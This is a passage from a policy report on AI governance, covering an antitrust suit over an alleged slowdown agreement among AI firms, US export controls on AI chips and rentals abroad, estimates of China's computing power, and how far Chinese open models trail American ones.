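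By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that some coordination would need a waiver of antitrust restrictions, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs claim potential harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and the pauses are weak evidence of one because OpenAI and Anthropic each had problems of their own to fix.

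AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They have found little support. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that an exemption could strengthen the largest developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

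Antitrust officials mostly say that companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about cyber threats. That policy covers technical warnings, but it doesn't clearly protect an agreement about when to train or release a model, which a slowdown needs.

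Gan's model gives the sceptics more support than its conclusions suggest. He chooses the common limit that maximises the developers' joint profits, without counting what customers lose by waiting for better models, which is how a cartel would choose its output. The limit also cuts the risk of catastrophe enormously in his model, so Anthropic's fears could be sincere even though it would benefit from a slowdown. But that benefit does suggest that the companies shouldn't set the pace themselves.

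A law that set the pace for every developer would avoid the Sherman Act problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also bind Meta. Amodei wrote in September that regulating all American frontier companies was the most effective method, since it covers those unwilling to cooperate. But Ferguson objected to regulation as well as to the exemption, and a new developer may find audits and evaluators much harder to afford than Anthropic does.

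## US export controls: limiting a competitor's supply of AI chips

Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown would keep the limits on China's access to AI chips that the United States has imposed since October 2022. With most goods, a buyer facing such limits would turn to another country's manufacturers. The limits work better with AI chips because one or two companies dominate each step in making them, and nearly all of those companies are in the United States or places friendly to it.

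### From a design to a rack

An AI chip starts as a design for tens of billions of transistors. The designer usually has no factory, so it sends the design to a manufacturer, which uses light to print it in layers onto a silicon wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost well over $100 million each. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so a standard 30-centimetre wafer fits only about 60, and defects spoil some of those.

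With ordinary memory, a processor this fast would spend most of its time waiting for data. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins several stacks to the processor on a shared silicon base. An assembler then builds the packaged chips into servers and racks.

| Step | Dominant firm | Home | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | AMD, Google with Broadcom |
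| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | none |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | ASE, Amkor |
| Server assembly | Foxconn | Taiwan | Quanta, Wistron, Super Micro |

Most of these companies are foreign, but US export law covers some products that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC's factories use American machines, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence. It still needs one after being built into a foreign server, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

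### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the general case for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Their group included researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They begin with computing power's importance to the most capable models, then argue that it has four properties that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack.

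Computing power is detectable because training or serving large models takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's satellite estimates support this for the largest sites. Small sites are much harder to find, since 750 H100s need only about one megawatt of IT power.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that a government can keep particular people from getting it. Algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because anyone who obtains one can copy it for almost nothing, whereas making a chip requires a factory. A weakness of export controls is that companies can rent chips instead of owning them, as Anthropic does, so a Chinese developer can rent them in a country that is free to buy them.

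Officials can count AI chips and measure their speed, so an export rule can set a numerical limit. However, a single number doesn't capture everything about a chip, and designers can build products that fall just below the limit.

The supply is also concentrated, as the table shows. This property helps export controls more than any other property does, because a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies. But the supply may not stay concentrated if the controls lead China to build its own supply chain.

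Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is developing AI, to influence who gets computing power, and to enforce rules on its use. Export controls mainly do the second. They are cautious about all three uses and disagreed with one another about which policies were desirable. The risks they list include better algorithms that make the limits less effective, dangerous models that need little computing power, and incentives to evade the rules or stop depending on controlled suppliers. China's response to the controls has since provided evidence about these incentives.

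### How the rules score a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

In the speed figure, a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but that speed is multiplied by 16 instead of 8, so the score is the same and a designer can't change it just by choosing which precision to advertise.

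Since October 2023 the rules have also used performance density, which is the TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could split a fast chip into several small ones that each scored below the limit.

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density (area 814 mm²) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
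| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 3,350 | 4,800 | 4,000 |

The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 and H200 are far above both limits. A milder category covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

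Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay out of both categories. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400 and its density is slightly below 3.2. Nvidia disabled most of the chip's arithmetic capacity but left it with very fast memory.

This made the H20 much worse for training than for inference. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100. But inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly to answer a request. The H20's memory bandwidth, which the 2023 limits didn't count, is about 20% higher than the H100's.

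### Four years of tightening and reversal

The original October 2022 rule covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than the full versions but the same arithmetic speed. A year later the Bureau dropped the connection test and introduced the limits above. It also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*.

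In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and expanded those on chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. These controls limit China's ability to make its own substitutes for the finished chips it is barred from buying, such as the H100.

The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of some trained models. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

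The new administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25% cut. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence, but they would now consider each application from an exporter in the United States on its merits. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits look tailored to AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and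 a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains excluded.

Exporters have to show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and they can't ship more than half as many units of a product to China as to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use them remotely. The supply conditions favour American builders such as Microsoft and Meta, which have been short of chips.

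On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Shipments then increased, but on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped sending China any licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200 and the H20. It has not publicly explained why (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

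### The rule on renting chips abroad

Two days later a rule on remote access took effect. Until then, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

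The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

This matches TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Running at 35% of their peak 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would take about 30 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, but only 13 days for one the size of Chinchilla's. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than those that rent frontier training clusters. A threshold that covered only giant training runs would have missed the experiments and inference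 that make up most of the demand.

Data centres that share computing work count together. A data centre that starts serving a large Chinese customer after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

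The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the shipment. Exporters now generally need a licence to ship to about 45 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Officials will review each application individually and have not explained what would lead them to approve one, so it is hard to tell how much rental the rule will stop.

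The legal basis for restricting chip rentals to Chinese companies is also uncertain. A commentary in the National Law Review says the Bureau of Industry and Security now claims that its 2023 rule already covered them. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to export law. The Bureau had also asked Congress for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate such services. A data centre that rented out chips in reliance on the earlier advice would have a good argument against punishment.

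### Bills before Congress

Three other bills came close to passing in early December. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last of the congressional leaders to approve attaching them to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one.

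The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill, as introduced in the House, would also give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips. Under the Match Act, the United States would negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on their companies. Negotiators have softened the bill so that companies like ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

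Here is where each measure stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First controls on chips and chipmaking tools | October 2022 | In force, with later changes |
| New limits on TPP and density | October 2023 | In force |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | December 2024 | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Never enforced; withdrawn in November 2026 |
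| Halt to H20 sales | April 2025 | Reversed in July 2025; Nvidia no longer ships licensed Hopper chips |
| Case-by-case licences for the H200 | January 2026 | In force; Nvidia no longer ships |
| Remote access and five-country rule | November 2026 | In force; open for comment until January 2027 |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | before Congress | Approved for the defence bill; not law |
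| Remote Access Security Act | before Congress | Passed by the House; not law |

The bills could still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. The politics have since turned against Nvidia because of a scandal over its ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that authorities have been investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. By November the administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

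### How many chips reached China

The best figures come from licence data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. From December 2025 to May 2026, chip companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and the Bureau approved 879,868, or 26%, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. If the companies had delivered all the approved chips, China would have gained between 0.9 million and 1.2 million H100 equivalents, depending on the mix of H200s and faster AMD chips. By comparison, OpenAI had about 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025.

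Approval does not reliably lead to delivery. The data lists orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others as "not shipped". But Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. If these were all H200s, at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Financial Express cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, which is consistent with a total of this size.

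It is much harder to reconcile with another figure in the same article, which is that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the assumed price, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the number is too high. If the number is roughly right, Beijing was holding up far more American chips than it had let in.

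Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the $5.30 per GPU-hour that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX, that sum would rent about 270,000 GPUs for one year or 54,000 for five. These figures suggest how much business the rule disrupted soon after it took effect, but not how large the whole market is.

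SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Licensed sales account for little of that, so most of these chips probably arrived illegally, unless the estimate includes A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold before the 2023 limits. A total of 1.5 gigawatts would power about 880,000 H100s if it covers the whole site, or chips equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s if it covers only IT equipment and the chips are as efficient as those in Colossus 2. The Center for a New American Security estimated earlier, in 2025, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone.

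In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of American technology to China. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, $2.5 billion would equip about 0.1 gigawatts of computing capacity, or 6% of SemiAnalysis's total. The charges are not convictions, and a court may find that the amount was smaller.

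Even if SemiAnalysis is right, the controls have kept a lot of computing power out of China. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than SemiAnalysis's minimum for all the restricted Nvidia chips in China. The requests for 3.4 million chips in six months also suggest that Chinese companies wanted many more than they could get, though applicants who expect officials to reject or reduce their orders have a reason to ask for more than they need.

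### What the controls are meant to achieve

The US government says it wants to keep advanced computing from supporting weapons development, cyberattacks and intelligence work that threaten American security. Members of Congress also want the United States to stay ahead commercially and technically. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the remote access rule would help "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026).

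Chip controls suit the second aim better than the first. Frontier developers need huge numbers of chips, while many military systems need far fewer, and an army could still get a few hundred even if controls left its country hundreds of thousands short. Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example of a danger that governments would need to deal with by other means. Controls may still slow military projects that depend on frontier models.

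The government's licensing decisions also fit poorly with the military aim. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they received approval for 272,000 chips, about 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Kessler defended H200 sales with an argument about market share, saying that allowing them under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

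### Whether they speed up Chinese chipmaking

Opponents say the controls have helped the Chinese companies they were supposed to hold back. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to regulate commercial satellite exports as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, and he expects chipmakers to do the same.

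The satellite precedent is serious, but European companies could already build most of a satellite. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Replacing that machine is much harder than replacing an American component. The precedent applies better to the Match Act, because pressure on ASML and Japanese toolmakers gives them a reason to design American technology out of their products.

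Supporters can also reply that China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. Events in 2026 support their argument. After the US permitted sales of the H200, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip and encouraged Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. If American sales kept Chinese buyers from switching to Huawei, the permission should have slowed the switch.

But the H200 test came after more than three years of controls, when Beijing had good reason to think that Washington might cut off supplies again, as it had with the H20. Unrestricted sales from 2022 onwards might have left Huawei with fewer customers, though there is no way to test this. Washington's repeated reversals may also have been worse than a consistent policy in either direction, because they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when American chips were legal.

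One objection to limiting exports of finished chips is that the limits create demand for Chinese manufacturers to fill. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory partly answer this objection, because they make that demand harder to meet. If China can't make enough good chips, it has to buy them or do without, whereas banning finished chips while leaving access to tools unrestricted would help it build its own industry.

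### Sales that American companies lose

Export controls reduce American companies' sales, which leaves them less money to spend on research. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion when the government halted H20 sales in 2025. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, where it had earned $2.4 billion in a single quarter.

The scarcity of chips in 2026 weakened the objection that export controls cost Nvidia sales. When TSMC and the memory makers can supply parts for only a limited number of chips, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to Alibaba can go to Microsoft instead. The H20 stock was an exception because Nvidia had built it for China. In a glut, every Chinese order that Nvidia turned down would be a lost sale, and chip companies would probably press harder for looser rules.

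Equipment makers lose more, because manufacturers elsewhere won't necessarily buy the machines that Chinese plants can't buy. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. If the Match Act passes, Dutch and Japanese companies would bear much of its cost, while the United States would get the strategic benefit. This may be why the bill starts with a period of negotiation.

### Rivalry between governments

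Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Controls could make China more determined to catch up and less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Supporters reply that a larger American lead would leave time for precautions.

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race between AI developers, but the teams can also be treated as countries. The model can then represent both the claim that export controls improve safety by widening the leader's lead and the claim that they reduce it by increasing enmity. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6. If controls widen the lead to 0.4 without affecting enmity, safety rises to 0.8. If they also raise enmity to 0.7, safety falls to about 0.57. In this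 model, controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

Nobody has measured either effect. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote access rule took effect, so the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. The controls also can't have caused all of the rivalry, because much of it predates them. Still, the model counts against the argument that a larger lead automatically makes the leader more careful. For a lead to improve safety, the leader has to use the extra time for precautions, which the export rules don't require American developers to do.

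## Chinese developers: competing with far fewer chips

Chinese companies have developed AI models under American chip controls since 2022, and by 2026 their best models trailed the best American ones by months rather than years. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the two sides' models as level, although it finds that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing. The wide gap in chips has not produced a similarly wide gap in models, which suggests that the quality of a developer's models does not depend on its chip supply alone.

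### Seven per cent of Colossus 2

Huawei, which designs China's most powerful AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site had 81,000 H100 equivalents on 6 November. That was about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, though Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's IT power. Horinger's Ascend chips delivered about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. China can probably supply the extra electricity, since Goujon and colleagues rate it ahead in energy.

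Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. If Meta's Hyperion has reached its projected 3.7 million by then, Horinger will have less than 4% of the capacity of the largest American site.

Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger than Horinger. It has had about 130,000 H100 equivalents since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is 12% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November.

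Chinese companies also rent many chips abroad, which makes their total hard to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published after the Super Micro smuggling charges of March 2026, adds up four sources:

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
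| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's AI computing power, which is estimated at 20 million H100 equivalents. It is only about 1.6 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Both estimates are rough, so their agreement may be partly luck.

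*Trends in AI Supercomputers* assigned computing power to countries by location, so a Malaysian site that serves ByteDance counts as Malaysian. It found 15% of the computing power in its dataset in China and 75% in the United States in early 2025. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 9% of the world total.

The American rule of November 2026 threatens the computing power that Chinese companies rent. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that this is about 30% of their AI computing power. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the rented computing power to grow from one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

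### Why Huawei can't make up the difference

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

One reason is the processor itself. China can't buy the EUV machines that print the finest circuits, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei could compensate with bigger processors, but these are more likely to contain defects. It has instead made them smaller, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. The most capable version of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

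High-bandwidth memory is scarcer still. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. The researchers' estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how much depends on that stockpile and on smuggling:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
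| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Half of the chips have slower memory, which suits the first stage of inference. In that stage the chip processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Writing the answer needs much more memory bandwidth.

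If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's lead in computing power would be the product of two advantages, in the amount of usable memory and in the arithmetic its chips perform for each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory makers are expected to catch up quickly, but Nvidia's faster chips offset most of the gain. The forecast assumes that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, will expand its high-bandwidth memory production twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as its domestic supply, Huawei would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028.

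Peak arithmetic speed understates how well Huawei's Ascend chips do some jobs and overstates how well they do others. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Ascends in inference but eight to ten in training. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but The Straits Times reports that the system costs $8 million, too much for smaller developers.

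### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report says that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and assumes a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken about 57 days. In January 2025 it released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Many investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

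The $5.6 million covered only V3's official training run. The report stated clearly that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also left out salaries, the price of buying the chips, and R1. Cunningham thinks a final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing in a model's development, which would raise V3's computing bill to at least $28 million at the same rental price. That is still only 6% of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. DeepSeek was very efficient, but a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have built V3.

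DeepSeek saved computation with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but he had to assume the amount of training data because Moonshot hasn't disclosed it.

The newer models are also more useful than R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with R1. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration.

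It is much less clear which of these models were trained partly on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. It previewed its V4 model in April 2026. DeepSeek had optimised V4 for Ascend, and Reuters reported that it had used the chips for some of the training. They could have been used only in the later stages, since post-training with reinforcement learning consists largely of inference.

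The best evidence for training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them, without naming the maker. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP over 33 days and finds the claim plausible, but LongCat performs like the smaller American models. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips. If that works, it will be much stronger evidence than LongCat.

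### How far behind the models are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Chinese companies make the leading open models, so these measurements are a reasonable guide to the Chinese lag.

On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. Four months may understate the lag, because 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

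Britain's AI Security Institute tests a narrower ability, carrying out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. The institute also ran a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute is less confident in this result because it has fewer such simulations and they have no active defenders.

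Two other sources give similar figures. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer tests of cyber skills and reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
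| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | Best available, September 2026 | about 7 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber capabilities, so the gap seemed to be closing. But AISI warned that open models might not match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. A later joint test by the British and American institutes gives that warning some support. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models in attacking computer systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

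### How large the lag should be

A developer with less computing power can match an older model by waiting for better methods. If methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by the same factor every year, the wait is

lag in years = ln(1 ÷ share of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year. Other estimates put the yearly reduction at around 6-fold or 16-fold. The next table applies all three rates to a developer with 7% of a rival's computing power, then works backwards from the measured lags.

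| Yearly factor | Expected lag with 7% | Share that fits a 4-month lag | Share that fits a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 years | 69% | 53% |
| 6 | 1.5 years | 55% | 35% |
| 16 | 1.0 year | 40% | 20% |

Improved methods would have to cut the computation needed about 95-fold a year for a developer with 7% of the computing power to trail by only seven months. That is hard to believe, so either computing power matters less than the formula assumes or 7% is the wrong share to use.

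### Why the measured lag is shorter

The 7% figure compares two whole sites, but a developer rarely needs a whole site for its final training run. Horinger's chips peak at about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, they could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in 12 days, or in two to four weeks after allowing for breakdowns. A run the size of Grok 4's would take eight months even without breakdowns. These estimates assume that Huawei could use the whole site as one cluster, which is doubtful because the site's AI buildings are in two separate zones. Still, a site of Horinger's size is large enough for the models that Chinese companies have been training.

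Chinese developers also seem to concentrate their chips on fewer projects. A final run as expensive as Grok 4's would have used about 5% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2025. Suppose a Chinese developer has 7% of a rival's research computing but puts 20% of it into the final run. Its run is then

7% × 20 ÷ 5 = 28%

as large as the rival's. With methods improving sixfold a year, the expected lag falls from a year and a half to eight and a half months. The 20% is at the top of Cunningham's range, and nobody outside these companies knows the true figure. But concentration could account for most of the puzzle.

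Published methods make it easier to concentrate in this way, because a follower can skip many experiments that the leader had to run. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that a shortage of chips also led Chinese developers to invent many of the efficient methods they publish. Yet published methods can't by themselves explain why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts, because the formula is already based on both sides having equally good methods. If American companies keep their best methods secret, the lag should be longer.

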